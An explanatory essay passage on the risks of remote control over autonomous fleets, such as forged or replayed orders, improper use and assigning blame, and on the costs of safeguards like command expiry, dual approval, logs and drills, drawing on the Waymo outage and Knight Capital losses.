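Short deadlines make false orders harder to catch. California gives a company two minutes to act on an emergency geofencing message, which leaves little time to phone the agency and confirm that it sent the message. An attacker may not even need to forge an order. Someone who records a genuine order to leave Oak Street could resend it the next day, and its signature would still be valid.

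Improper use is harder to detect than impersonation. Suppose the manager of a taxi fleet orders its cars to avoid the street where a competitor has opened a depot, and gives "congestion" as the reason. The manager has the authority to redirect cars, the signature is genuine, and the cars follow the order. Only someone who compares the stated reason with the actual traffic could discover the abuse.

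The danger grows as more agents depend on one organisation. The Starlink outage was an accident, but it showed how much of the Navy's test depended on a single private company. A company whose failure can halt a fleet may also be able to halt it on purpose, or threaten to do so in a dispute over prices.

### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose a remote operator orders a car to stop on a fast road and a lorry hits it. It seems fair to hold the operator's employer responsible if the order was unreasonable given what the operator knew. If the order was sensible but the car stopped in the middle lane when it could have reached the hard shoulder, the car's designer is at fault. An official who demanded the stop may share the blame, unless the operator misled them about where the car was.

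Responsibility for harm is harder to assign when nobody issued an override, because there is no order to examine. In the Knight case, the SEC held the firm responsible for inadequate controls, without needing to find an employee who should have intervened. It dated the violation from July 2011 at the latest, more than a year before the losses. This approach gives companies a reason to prepare before anything goes wrong.

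It is less clear when Waymo should have suspended its service. Koopman's view that it should have acted at the first sign of trouble is easier to hold in hindsight. Suspending at noon would have removed transport from a city in difficulty while the cars were still operating adequately. By 5:30, the case for suspending was strong. To judge the delay fairly, the city would need to know how long the stopped cars blocked traffic, which Waymo also declined to disclose.

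The rules on blame also influence how controllers behave. Operators will hesitate to intervene if the law punishes only harmful overrides. If it punishes only failures to intervene, they will stop fleets at the slightest doubt, blocking ambulances.

### Safeguards and their price

Designers can protect agents against a bad controller, but most protections also slow down or sometimes block a good one.

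| Safeguard | Mainly limits | Cost in speed or availability |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | Impersonation | Usually milliseconds, but a lost key blocks genuine orders |
| Expiring commands | Old and repeated orders | Constant renewal, which fails when the link does |
| Narrow authority | Errors and improper use | Delay when an emergency needs a power the controller lacks |
| Logs | Improper use and disputes over blame | Little, unless an order has to wait for a central log |
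| Dual approval | Errors and improper use | The wait for a second person |
| Appeal | Errors and improper use that last | None if it comes afterwards, but a delay if it comes first |
| Drills | Absence and overload | Service lost during the drill |

How a command should expire depends on what it does. If a robot has a ten-second permission to enter a workshop and the link fails, the permission lapses and the robot stays out, which is usually safe. If the robot is banned from entering because a person is inside, letting the ban lapse could be fatal. A sensible rule is to let permissions expire quickly and keep bans in force until someone lifts them or a generous time limit runs out. Renewing short permissions also takes capacity, since 1,000 robots that each renew one every ten seconds send 100 requests a second.

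Dual approval is best kept for decisions that can wait. If two people must agree and each is available 99 per cent of the time, both are available only about 98 per cent of the time. Allowing any two of three people to approve raises this to 99.97 per cent, but the order still has to wait for the second answer. At Knight, each minute of waiting would have cost about $10 million. Yet the SEC concluded that a second person's check of the software update could have averted the whole event. One person should therefore be able to stop a trading program, but two should have to agree before anyone changes or restarts it. Stopping a whole fleet of cars is itself dangerous, so a single person's authority might cover only one car or one district.

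The timing of appeals involves a similar choice. An urgent order, such as a geofencing message, can be reviewed afterwards, but a company can reasonably ask for a hearing before a restriction that will last for months. A later appeal is of little use without a log, which should be kept where the controller's operator cannot edit it.

Drills test whether all of this works. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman's view that after the blackout, regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. Smart Cities Dive quotes a paper with similar advice, that officials should not wait for an emergency to check whether companies can meet their obligations. Cutting off the controller for an hour every three months adds four hours of downtime a year to the 8.8 hours already expected from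 a controller that is available 99.9 per cent of the time. A company can limit the disruption by testing part of the fleet at a quiet time, but a small test would not have revealed the overload in San Francisco, which came from hundreds of cars sending requests for help on the same evening.

A drill can also cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Over a weekend in October 2011, Knight used test data to rehearse recovering from a disaster. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices automatically, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its list for future drills but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.
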